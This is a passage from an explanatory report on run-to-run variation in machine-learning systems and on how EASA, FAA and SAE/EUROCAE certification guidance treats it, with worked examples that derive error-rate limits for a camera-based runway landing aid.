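The engineers then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. They measured the slowdown in a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. Generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after they improved one kernel. The improved version took 62% longer than the default, although the company had not put much work into optimising it.

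Later measurements of the slowdown vary. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of 34.35% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), those benchmarks were run with the server's cache switched off, so the figure excludes any effect on the cache. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. Batch-invariant modes can also restrict the choice of hardware. The mode in vLLM, another program for running language models, requires recent NVIDIA GPUs such as the H100, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*.

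Gond and colleagues proposed a method with less overhead. The server generates tokens with the fast kernels, then periodically recomputes a group of them in a batch of fixed shape. If a token differs, the server discards it and everything after it and continues from the last token that matched. More than half the requests in their tests finished without a correction, and requests that do not need repeatability skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) describes padding each batch to a repeatable shape so that the kernels always divide the work in the same way, though the padding uses some of the server's capacity.

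Running requests one at a time does not always prevent different outputs. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that outputs still varied when every request was sent alone, because the server sometimes reused stored results for the beginning of a prompt. The server then had fewer tokens to process at once, which changed the arithmetic just as a different batch would.

A landing aid can be designed to avoid most of this variation. If its computer always processes one image of one size, with fixed kernels and no atomic adds, the arithmetic is the same on every run. This leaves some processor capacity idle, because the engineers cannot fill it with other work whenever there is room. They could still reintroduce the variation by accident. Suppose the aircraft has two cameras, and the computer processes both images as a batch of two but switches to a batch of one when the second camera fails.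 The corners located in the first camera's image may then shift slightly, even though the fault does not affect that image. Always processing a batch of two, with a blank image in place of a missing one, would remove the effect.

### Deliberate randomness

Language models usually vary because their designers want them to. At each step the model computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

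pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 67% at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at T = 0.1. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting programs always choose the token with the highest score.

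Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw without adding computing time. The user loses variety, which matters for creative writing but hardly for reading back a clearance to a pilot. But the most probable token can still be wrong, and the outputs can still vary with the batch, as they did in the Feynman experiment.

A vision network can also have deliberate randomness from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off before use, but some leave it on, run each input several times and treat the spread of the answers as a sign of the network's uncertainty. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, tested a version that averages 20 runs and gives each hidden unit a 20% chance of being off in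 each run.

Averaging several runs reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. If a corner position varies between runs with a standard deviation of two pixels, the average of 20 independent runs has a standard deviation of 2/√20, or about 0.45 pixels. Engineers can make the result fully repeatable by choosing 20 patterns of switched-off units beforehand and using the same ones for every image. The model must still run 20 times per image instead of once.

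### What a fixed seed changes

When a system draws random numbers in operation, fixing the seed makes it repeatable, provided the arithmetic is repeatable too, but does not make it more accurate on new inputs. Suppose a randomised landing aid makes a fresh draw on each run, and let q(x) be the probability that it gives a wrong position for image x. Its error rate over new images is E[q(X)], the average of q over those images. Now suppose the designer picks a seed at random and resets the generator to it before every image. The aid is then either always right or always wrong on any given image, and the probability that the seed makes it wrong on x is q(x). Averaged over the possible seeds, the error rate is therefore still E[q(X)].

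Suppose the probability q(x) that the aid fails on image x is one in 5,000 for every image. With fresh random draws, the aid would fail on about 200 images in each pass through a million, and on a different 200 each time. With a fixed seed, it would typically also fail on about 200, but on the same images in every pass. The fixed seed lets engineers reproduce a failure, but it doesn't reduce the chance of failure when a crew encounters a new image.

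Training a network with many seeds and keeping the one that tests best may improve accuracy very little. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times. Its average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds gave more than 95%. He then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so nearly all of their advantage was luck with the particular test images. Jordan found exceptions when training was unstable and when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. The second exception matters to an airline that takes a landing aid to a new region, because networks with equal test results may have different error rates there.

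A seed controls only the random draws. *Reproducible by Seed?* reports that image generators with a fixed seed still gave different images in different batches. Keeping the seed also does not preserve a network's answers when the training data changes. Prastalo and Jablonka trained pairs of chemistry classifiers on different random resamples of the same data, and the two classifiers in a pair disagreed on 8.0–21.8% of the test molecules, depending on the dataset. Their accuracies differed by only 1.3–4.2 percentage points on average.

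### Variation in execution time

A network can always give the same output but take longer to compute it on some runs. Suppose the landing aid's camera takes 20 images a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one. A simple frozen network does the same number of multiplications on every image, but the computer may have to wait for parameters to arrive from memory. If one result takes 70 milliseconds, the autopilot must use the previous corner positions or go without any. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second moves another 1.4 metres in the extra 20 milliseconds. Engineers who later replay the image on an idle computer will get the right corners on time and see no fault.

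The design therefore has to allow for the worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take on its hardware under any permitted conditions. EASA includes it among the requirements applicants should write under IMP-01. Engineers can't find it by timing alone, because the slowest combination of events may not occur in any of the timed runs. They have to analyse how the processor works and add a margin, which requires a faster computer, a smaller network or fewer images per second.

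Processors with several cores make the analysis harder. The cores share memory and the connections to it, so a core drawing a weather map can delay one that is detecting the runway. Engineers call this interference. For such processors, EASA expects applicants to use AMC 20-193, its guidance on multicore processors, to identify the ways cores can interfere with each other and verify that their countermeasures work. Applicants can reserve part of the shared memory for the network, schedule each core's access to it, or leave the other cores idle while the network runs. Each of these options gives up some of the performance gained by using several cores.

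EASA says that GPUs will need new guidance of their own, citing their "very complex interference mechanisms" and "non-deterministic pipelining". Pipelining means starting one operation before the previous one has finished. If the overlap varies from run to run, the execution time can vary too, and in a program with atomic adds this can change the output. The agency considers its existing hardware guidance sufficient for some other kinds of chip, including field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. An applicant who chooses one of these chips does not have to wait for GPU guidance, but must convert the network for hardware very different from the GPUs on which developers usually train, and show that its outputs stay within the tolerances.

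## How aviation guidance treats non-determinism

Aircraft software developers normally follow DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), and developers of the surrounding systems follow ARP4754B (ED-79B). Both standards were written for conventional designs. For machine learning, EASA has published several issues of its Concept Paper, a special condition for particular projects and a first set of proposed rules, and the FAA has published a roadmap. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) is drafting a standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. Very little of the new material is binding yet.

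| Document | Date | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and ARP4754B | 2011 and 2023 | Industry standards that authorities accept as a way to comply with binding rules |
| EASA special condition SC-AI-01 | April 2022 | Final, and binding on the projects to which EASA applies it |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Exploratory |
| FAA Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance | 2024 | Exploratory |
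| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Exploratory, and still a draft |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | In preparation | Proposed industry standard |

### Software levels without failure rates

Conventional software gets an assurance level but no probability of failure. EASA's Concept Paper explains that safety analysts treat only hardware as failing at random and do not quantify the reliability of software itself. They rely instead on development assurance, and on the system's architecture to limit the harm from errors shared by computers running the same program. DO-178C warns against reading a software level as a failure rate.

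This convention has a large effect on the calculated failure rate. Suppose the landing aid's camera fails twice in 100,000 flight hours and its computer fails once. If conventional software finds the runway, the calculated failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, with nothing added for the software. If a neural network finds the runway instead and misplaces it on one approach in 5,000, an aircraft that makes one approach every two flight hours will get a wrong position at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than three times the hardware failure rate. An analyst who gave the network an assurance level but no failure rate would leave out most of the occasions on which the crew lack a correct position.

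### Whether DO-178C demands determinism

DO-178C contains no objective requiring that the same input always give the same output, although engineers often say that it requires deterministic software. This belief may come from the 1992 version, DO-178B, under which developers could qualify only deterministic tools, meaning tools that produce the same output from the same input in the same environment. That restriction applied to compilers, test programs and other tools that developers use on the ground, not to the software in the aircraft.

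DO-178C includes checks on several causes of variation. Source code reviewers look for variables that the program reads before giving them a value, tasks that can overwrite each other's data, and problems with floating-point arithmetic and worst-case execution time. A program that reads an uninitialised variable, for example, uses whatever value is already in that memory, so its output may change from run to run. Removing all these faults usually makes the software repeatable, although repeatability does not appear by name in any objective.

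Testing under DO-178C assumes, though the text does not say so, that one run of a test represents all the others. For each test, developers write down the expected result and the criteria for a pass, which can include a range. If the requirement allows a computed height to be within ten feet of the true one, and the true height is 500 feet, a program that returns 502 feet on one run and 504 on the next passes both times. The outputs therefore don't have to be identical, but the assumption is only justified if every run stays within the range, which is the envelope property described earlier. A program that leaves the range on one run in 1,000 will almost certainly pass a test that developers run once, and its test record will look the same as that of a program that never leaves the range.

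A repeatable neural network meets this condition but still fits the standard poorly. From level C upward, developers have to show that their tests execute every statement in the program. In conventional software, an unexecuted statement may point to a missing test or to code that no requirement calls for. The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, with few decisions, so a test with one runway photograph may execute every statement. The developers would then have full statement coverage but know almost nothing about how the network behaves on other photographs.

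### The gap that the industry identified

The SAE and EUROCAE committee began in 2019 with members from industry, authorities and universities. In April 2021 it published a statement of concerns as AIR6988 and ER-022. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by SAE International and EUROCAE for an FAA meeting, summarises the gap the committee found: a machine-learning model's design comes from data, people cannot directly understand it, and its details do not trace directly to functional needs.

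Output that varies from run to run is not on that list, which supports the view that repeatability is a secondary problem. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly attributes the shortcomings of DO-178 to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

The committee proposes to keep most of the existing structure. ARP4754 would still govern the system, DO-178C would govern ordinary software items, and DO-254 would govern ordinary electronic hardware items. The new standard would cover the level between the system and these items, which the committee calls the machine-learning constituent and which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. For the landing aid, the constituent would include the network and the program that crops and scales each photograph, but the display of the runway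 position could stay entirely under DO-178C.

### EASA's stability objectives

In Issue 02, EASA accepts that machine learning brings new limits to predictability. It attributes them to the statistical nature of the applications and the complexity of the models, and does not cite a lack of repeatability. The agency wants systems with machine learning to be at least as safe as traditional systems. It also points out that uncertainty is not new to aviation. Engineers often lack precise failure rates for components, and existing guidance requires them to allow for this without compromising safety.

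EASA's learning-assurance process is W-shaped. It adds a second V to the V-shaped diagram of conventional development, in which requirements run down one side and verification runs up the other. Applicants define the component's requirements and operational design domain, prepare the data, choose a type of model, train it, and test it on data not used in training. They then convert the model for its target computer and test it again. Near the end, they check once more that the domain and datasets were appropriate. Several of the process's objectives concern different kinds of stability.

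| Objective | What varies | What the applicant should provide |
|---|---|---|
| LM-07 | The data used for training | Evidence that the training process is reproducible |
| LM-11 | Training data, labels, initial parameters, optimisation method or settings | An analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm |
| LM-12 | The input in operation, for example through sensor noise | Verification that the trained model is stable across the whole operational design domain |
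| LM-13 | Conditions, from snow and fog to unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs | Verification that the trained model is robust |
| IMP-09 | The input in operation, after conversion of the model | Verification that the inference model is stable |

EASA's glossary defines determinism as identical outputs for identical inputs, but none of these objectives requires it. The closest is the verification of the converted model. To show that conversion has preserved the model's properties, EASA suggests, among other methods, running the same test data through the original and converted models and checking that the results match. However, this compares two versions of the model, and the applicant may set a tolerance for the difference.

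LM-07 also uses "reproducible" in a weaker sense than producing the same model each time. EASA connects the word with variance, meaning here the sensitivity of a trained model to small changes in the training data. A very flexible model may fit chance features of one set of photographs and turn out quite different when trained on another. EASA therefore wants applicants to choose a type of model that is only as complex as the task requires, and to estimate its variance by methods such as resampling the data. For example, engineers might train ten networks on ten resampled sets of runway photographs. If the average corner error is between 1.9 and 2.1 pixels for every network, the process is reproducible in this sense, even though no two networks have the same parameters.

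A stable average error does not rule out other kinds of instability. Le and Cao's digit classifiers varied far more in robustness than in accuracy, so an applicant who measured only accuracy under LM-11 would have reported a stable learning algorithm. The evidence for LM-12 and LM-13 therefore has to come from the particular network that will be used in flight.

EASA's definition of a stable model limits input changes to δ and output changes to ε but doesn't set either value, so applicants have to choose both to meet LM-12. For the landing aid, δ could come from measurements of the camera's noise and ε from the largest jump in position the autopilot can tolerate. The applicant then tests ordinary cases, edge cases (where one operating condition has a rare value), and corner cases (where at least two do). Low sun might be an edge case, and low sun on a wet runway might be a corner case.

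No useful detector with a yes-or-no output can meet this definition of stability everywhere. Suppose engineers fade a photograph of a clear runway, in tiny steps, into one of an empty field. At some step the landing aid has to switch from reporting a runway to reporting none, and there a change far smaller than δ flips the answer. EASA's list of cases to test includes singular points, where a function stops being well behaved, and the switching point is one of them. An applicant could instead apply the stability limit to the detector's score, and separately justify what the system does when the score is close to the threshold.

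EASA initially excluded items at levels A and B. It set a stricter initial limit for unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, accepting such models only at level D because the methods for bounding their errors on new data are less mature. A designer may give different levels to separate machine-learning components in one system if the safety analysis supports it.

### EASA's proposed rules and Issue 03

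EASA published NPA 2025-07 in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal would introduce detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a generic framework for data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, which a second proposal would apply to the regulations of each aviation domain. AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

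EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 the basis of the work. Applicants can therefore reasonably treat its stability objectives as the starting point for the rules, although the final wording may differ. *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, calls the proposed requirements technology-independent. Such requirements could let applicants choose evidence suited to their kind of model.

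EASA (2026) invited comments on proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper until 12 August and described it as the last Concept Paper planned under its current roadmap. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 applications. EASA's Levels 1 to 3 describe how much authority a system has and are separate from assurance levels A to E. At Level 1, the system assists a person who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override any of them. At Level 3, it has full authority, with a person monitoring from a distance or nobody involved.

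Both additions make predictability harder to establish. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, so there may be no correct output to compare against for a given input. Such models often control something, so their outputs affect their later inputs. If a network steers an aircraft slightly further left on one run than on another, the camera records a slightly different scene a moment later, and the two runs may diverge even though the network would give the same output for the same image. An engineer would have to judge the aircraft's whole approach instead of a single output. At Level 3, there may also be no pilot to notice the error, so the same wrong output can contribute to a more severe failure condition.

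The most detailed public description of the draft's approach is a personal blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which covers only the opening chapters and deserves some caution. According to the post, EASA acknowledges that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims to keep uncertainty bounded and managed. The applicant would show that an output arose within the declared operational design domain, rather than trace it to a requirement. This is much weaker evidence about any single output, because a network can be wrong well inside its domain.

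The post also describes a proposal called net safety benefit, under which EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant showed that a system made operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set floor. If EASA keeps its exclusion of levels A and B, the reduction could make a level B function eligible for machine learning. Critics may object that a benefit elsewhere in the operation does not reduce the chance of a particular wrong output. A supporter could reply that passengers care about the total risk, and that refusing a system that prevents more accidents than it causes would lead to more deaths.

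### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA has started with individual applications and left general standards for later. Applicants bring a particular design to the agency, and the two sides settle open questions through issue papers, which record a certification problem and the agency's position on it. Under its 2024 roadmap, the FAA continues this approach, working out what evidence particular uses need before it supports broader standards. This approach lets the FAA learn from real designs, but issue papers usually stay between the agency and the applicant, so other developers learn little from them until the agency turns what it has learned into general guidance.

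In the roadmap, the FAA distinguishes learned systems, which are frozen before use, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. Two aircraft that leave the factory with identical learning systems may give different outputs for the same photograph a month later. Each system could still be repeatable in the strict sense, because its parameters are part of its state and the two states now differ. To replay an event, an investigator would need a record of the parameters at that moment. More seriously, the tests in the certification file would have been run on a network that neither aircraft still uses.

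### The joint standard

The draft of ARP6983 / ED-324 avoids this difficulty by excluding models that learn in service. SAE International and EUROCAE told an FAA meeting in August 2025 that the first issue covers only supervised learning, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and for air traffic systems. Developers could not use it for items above level C. A later issue would add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

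The draft joint standard's limits nearly match those in EASA's Issue 02, but they differ for air traffic systems. These systems have their own two scales of assurance level, on which 1 is the most demanding. The draft extends to AL 3 on one scale and SWAL 2 on the other, both of which EASA excluded. A developer of an air traffic tool could therefore follow the joint standard in full and still fall outside what EASA planned to accept at first.

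The committee's slides contain two statements about errors that are hard to reconcile. The first is that a deployed model is software, and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This reflects the traditional view that software does not fail at random. The second is that the standard takes a performance-based approach, because safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error.

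Developers can keep the old rule that software is either right or wrong if a model counts as correct when it meets a required error rate. Suppose the system's designers allow the landing aid to misplace the runway on one image in 5,000, or 200 in a million. A network that fails on 150 images in a representative million is then correct software, and none of those failures is a software fault. The uncertainty is now in the requirement, which allows for some wrong answers. Someone still has to decide whether that rate is safe for the aircraft and show that the rate measured on the test images will hold in service. A safety analyst would be misled if they took "correct" to mean that the software contributes nothing to the probability of a wrong position.

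The committee treats the supporting hardware, including graphics processors and sensors, as ordinary hardware that fails at random. This works for a chip that burns out, because engineers can give it a failure rate. It is less clear how this applies to a graphics processor whose parallel cores finish in a different order each time. The processor has not failed, so its failure rate would not include this variation.

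An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, which suggests that much remained unsettled. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but the publication target has since moved to the end of 2026.

### Certification projects

EASA began dealing with real applications before its rules were finished. According to its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), applicants had proposed to build trained neural networks into their designs. The document is a special condition, an extra requirement that EASA imposes when the normal specifications do not cover a novel feature. It relates to small aeroplanes and requires applicants to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in Issue 01 of the Concept Paper (December 2021), which covers only Level 1 systems.

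A discussion paper thus became binding on particular projects. EASA held no separate consultation on the special condition, reasoning that the technical content had already been through ten weeks of public comment. It said the special condition was needed because existing specifications did not adequately cover the assessment of ethics or explainability, which means giving people useful information about how a system reaches its results. EASA did not give non-determinism as a reason, but its list of machine-learning challenges included the limits to human understanding of models with a "stochastic origin", meaning the randomness of training.

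A special condition sets out what an applicant must demonstrate, but it is not evidence that any applicant has succeeded. The industry expected an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft to be certified in 2026, but its approval remains unconfirmed. EASA's published use cases, which include a landing system from its project with Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from its project with Boeing, apply the guidance only in part. They show that engineers can write down an operational design domain and work through many of the objectives, but they cannot show how much evidence of stability an authority would consider sufficient.

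At its conference in Cologne in September 2026, EASA presented ten AI projects chosen from 50 entries. AVweb describes one of them, from Kairós Aeroespacial, as a cockpit system that helps crews organise information and compare options. The company stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker, but this limits the consequences of a wrong output only if the pilot has the time and information to recognise the error.

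### Language models

In Issue 02, EASA classed large language models as hybrid AI, a category of combined techniques that it planned to address later, so its objectives for supervised and unsupervised learning did not cover them. The first issue of the joint standard would not readily accommodate them either, because developers usually go well beyond supervised learning, training a model to predict the next token in unlabelled text and then adjusting it with reinforcement learning.

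According to mefby, proposed Issue 03 explicitly brings them within scope and would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. The draft is exploratory and does not authorize installing a language model in a cockpit.

Some existing stability objectives would be hard to apply to a model that is bought already trained. Under LM-11, an applicant examines how the result of training changes with the data and the initial parameters, but a company that buys a finished model normally has neither the training data nor the means to retrain it. If the model runs on the supplier's server, the supplier may also change it without the operator's knowledge, so earlier test results may no longer apply to the model in use.

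The definition behind LM-12 raises a more basic problem, because it depends on a distance between inputs. Engineers can compare two photographs by measuring the difference in brightness at each pixel, but sentences have no equally natural measure. "Cleared to land runway 27 left" and "cleared to land runway 27 right" differ by one word, but a useful system must respond to them differently. A controller could also express the first clearance in quite different words, and the response should stay the same. An applicant would have to define closeness by meaning and find a reliable way to measure it.

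Repeatability is easier to achieve than this kind of stability. An operator can turn off random sampling and use batch-invariant arithmetic, as in the experiments described earlier, and get the same answer to the same words every time. However, the model may still misread the clearance when the controller rephrases it.

Language models could enter aviation sooner as tools used outside the aircraft. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed that an AI tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Suppose an engineer asks a language model to draft test cases for the landing aid and gets a different set each time. Nobody could have qualified such a tool under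 the old sentence in DO-178B. EASA's approach would let the engineer use it without qualifying it, if a colleague checks every test case against the requirements and checks that every requirement has a test.

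## From a hazard to a bound on the model's errors

Under EASA's stability objectives, applicants choose their own limits. Under the draft joint standard, a model counts as correct once it meets a required error rate. Both require a calculation that starts from a failure condition and its probability target and ends with a limit on how often the network may be wrong and by how much. Issue 02 of the Concept Paper gives a nine-step example. Four of the steps refer to anticipated means of compliance, which are methods EASA expects to accept as meeting an objective.

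| Step | What the applicant does | In the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the model's inputs and outputs, and the conventional processing before and after it | One image in, four corner positions out; ordinary software scales the image and later computes the aircraft's position |
| 2 | List the failure modes (SA-01-6) | No runway reported, or a runway in the wrong place |
| 3 | Choose metrics and provisional thresholds (SA-01-2) | Share of images with a corner more than five pixels out |
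| 4 | Translate the metrics into a probability for each failure mode (SA-01-7) | From wrong images to wrong positions per approach |
| 5 | Estimate the generalisation gap and set a margin | Allow for more errors in flight than in development |
| 6 | Repeat the translation with the margin included (SA-01-8) | A higher, more cautious probability |
| 7 | Work out how later processing changes the probabilities | A filter ignores brief jumps |
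| 8 | Study the inputs with unusually large errors and find remedies | Snow, or low sun on a wet runway |
| 9 | Derive the safety requirements | A maximum error rate, excluded conditions, filter settings |

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on the data used to develop it and its expected error on new data from the same source.

### Setting the target

Suppose the landing aid shows the crew their position relative to the runway, and the engineers class a wrong position without a warning as a major failure condition. The limit is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The camera and the computer can also cause this error, so the designers allot the network half the limit, 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. If the aircraft makes one approach every two flight hours and uses the aid each time, the network may cause the error on at most 10⁻⁵ of approaches. If the aid runs for the last three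 minutes of each approach, 20 approaches make up one operating hour, and the network's limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per operating hour. The network's three limits are equivalent, but an engineer who confused operating hours with flight hours would be wrong by a factor of 40.

A missed runway is a separate failure mode with its own limit. It leaves the display blank, which the crew will notice, so the engineers might class it as minor.

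### Why accuracy is not a failure probability

Suppose that in tests the network places a corner more than five pixels from its true position on one image in 10,000. Its accuracy is 99.99%, but its error rate of 10⁻⁴ per image is not yet the probability of any event in the safety analysis.

Accuracy is an average over the images the engineers tested. Suppose 2% of those images show snow, and the network is wrong on 0.4% of the snow images and 0.002% of the rest. Its average error rate is about one in 10,000. For an airline that meets snow on 30% of its approaches, the same network is wrong on about one image in 820, twelve times as often. EASA reminds applicants that errors estimated from development data are "quantities on average". *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, treats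 a match between the data in operation and the data planned for in development as a prerequisite for any guarantee on new inputs.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. A corner six pixels out and a corner 400 pixels out each count as one wrong image. The average error in pixels does include size, but it doesn't show how often large errors occur. A network that is always two pixels out has the same average error as one that is one pixel out on 99% of images and 101 pixels out on the rest. Under a five-pixel limit, only the second network fails, on one image in a hundred.

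Training also usually doesn't account for how much harm an error causes. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, a car's pedestrian detector can make two kinds of mistake. Missing a pedestrian is catastrophic, while detecting one who isn't there is only major, since it leads to needless hard braking. The usual cost functions don't distinguish between the two. Delseny and colleagues discuss a proposal to train networks to minimise expected harm instead, but point out that aviation standards define risk differently, by severity and probability.

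Suppose engineers assign a harm of 1 to a needless go-around, in which the crew breaks off the approach and climbs away, and a harm of 1,000 to a landing short of the runway. A network that causes 9,000 needless go-arounds and one short landing has the same total harm as one that causes ten short landings and no go-arounds. The rules set a separate limit for each class of severity, so an authority could accept one network and reject the other.

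Finally, engineers measure accuracy per image, but safety targets are per flight hour. Delseny and colleagues convert between the two using the number of times an hour the system has to recognise something. A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. This conversion treats each obstacle as a single decision, but the camera photographs an obstacle many times as the car approaches, so the engineers also need to know whether mistakes come singly or in groups.

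### Errors in consecutive images

Suppose the landing aid processes 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour. At an error rate of one in 10,000, it gets 3.6 images wrong per hour on average. The software that processes the network's output ignores brief jumps, so the displayed position becomes wrong only when five images in a row are wrong.

Write p for the error rate, 10⁻⁴. A run of at least five wrong images begins at a particular image if the one before it is right, and that image and the next four are wrong. If errors are independent, the probability is

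(1 − p) × p⁵ ≈ (10⁻⁴)⁵ = 10⁻²⁰.

The expected number of such runs is therefore

36,000 × 10⁻²⁰ = 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per hour,

or one in about 300 billion years of continuous operation. The aid would meet its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ by a factor of more than 500 billion.

This figure is not credible. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft moves only seven metres between images, so the camera captures almost the same scene. If a wet road looks like a runway in one image, it will probably look like one in the next. Suppose that an error persists to the next image with probability 0.9, while the overall error rate is still one in 10,000.

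- The average run of wrong images lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 images.
- The 3.6 wrong images an hour therefore come in 3.6/10 = 0.36 runs an hour.
- A run reaches five images if the error persists four times, which has a probability of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656.
- The number of runs of at least five images is 0.36 × 0.656 ≈ 0.24 an hour.

The crew would see a wrong position about once every four operating hours, or on 1.2% of approaches, which is about 1,200 times the limit. Both calculations use the same accuracy, but their results differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. If r is the probability that an error persists, the general formula is 36,000 × p(1 − r)r⁴.

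| Probability that an error persists | Average run of wrong images | Runs of at least five per operating hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent errors) | 1 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.035 |

Even if only one wrong image in ten is followed by another, the aid fails to meet its target. When the probability that another wrong image follows is 0.99, there are fewer long runs of wrong images than at 0.9, but the average run lasts ten seconds, during which the aircraft flies 700 metres.

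The probability that a real error persists depends on its cause. Sensor noise may spoil one image, while a confusing road spoils every image until it leaves the camera's view. Engineers have to estimate these probabilities from recorded approaches with the images kept in order, because a test set of shuffled single images doesn't show which errors persist.

The engineers can also avoid modelling the pattern by changing what they measure. EASA suggests under SA-01-8 that applicants define the error in a quantity that reflects the hazard. The engineers could score a whole approach as 1 if it contains five wrong images in a row, and 0 otherwise. The average score is then the failure probability per approach, however the errors cluster. The drawback is that the 1,800 images of an approach now count as one test.

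### Margins, filters and excluded conditions

Running the calculation backwards gives the bound on the network's error rate, p. With 1,800 images per approach and errors that persist with probability 0.9, the expected number of long runs of errors per approach is 1,800 × p × 0.1 × 0.656, or about 118p. To keep this below 10⁻⁵, p must be below about 8.5 × 10⁻⁸, or about one wrong image in 12 million.

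The margin for the generalisation gap makes the requirement even harder to meet. If the engineers can show only that the gap is less than 10⁻³, a network that made no mistakes on the development images might still be wrong on one new image in 1,000, about 12,000 times the permitted rate. Delseny and colleagues estimated that one classical bound would need at least 10¹⁵ training samples to limit the gap to 10⁻⁵ for a deep network. EASA foresees margins too large to be useful, and suggests that the applicant either constrain the learning process to get a stronger bound or change the system around the network.

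The most obvious change is a slower filter. EASA expects that processing the model's output will usually improve performance or reduce the effect of the model's failures, but a filter works well only against brief errors. If the landing aid ignored errors until 20 images in a row were wrong, instead of five, the rate would fall only from 0.24 to 0.05 an hour. To meet the limit, it would have to wait for 73 images. The aircraft would fly about 500 metres in that time, and the aid would need another source, such as inertial sensors, to keep its position up to date.

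In the eighth step, the applicant looks for the parts of the operational design domain where large errors are concentrated, then restricts the model's use there or adds protection. Excluding snow in the earlier example would reduce the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000. The airline would lose the aid for much of the winter, and the rate would still be more than 200 times too high. The requirements from the ninth step would therefore have to include a separate function that catches the network's errors, unless the developers could greatly improve the network.

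Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) did a similar exercise with a real runway-finding network in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. Their illustrative hazard analysis classed failure to detect the runway as major and allowed it on one in 10,000 approaches. On validation images, the network's average precision, a common measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1, was 0.99 for the runway corners and 0.89 for the box around the runway. These scores are not failure probabilities, so the team estimated one by testing the network on simulated cases at various distances and glide-path angles, weighting each case by how often they expected it to occur.

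The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. The estimation was deliberately stopped early to illustrate what an applicant can do after missing a target. One option was to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit.

Their comparison has a weakness, however, because the limit is per approach, while 5.8 × 10⁻³ is the probability of failure in one randomly chosen simulated case, with a single distance and angle. An approach covers a range of distances, so if the network fails three miles out on steep approaches, every steep approach that begins further out will include a failure. The system also has a tracker, which follows the corners from image to image, and a health monitor, which checks for impossible shapes and sudden jumps. These may catch many of the failures, but the probability per approach would have to be calculated separately.

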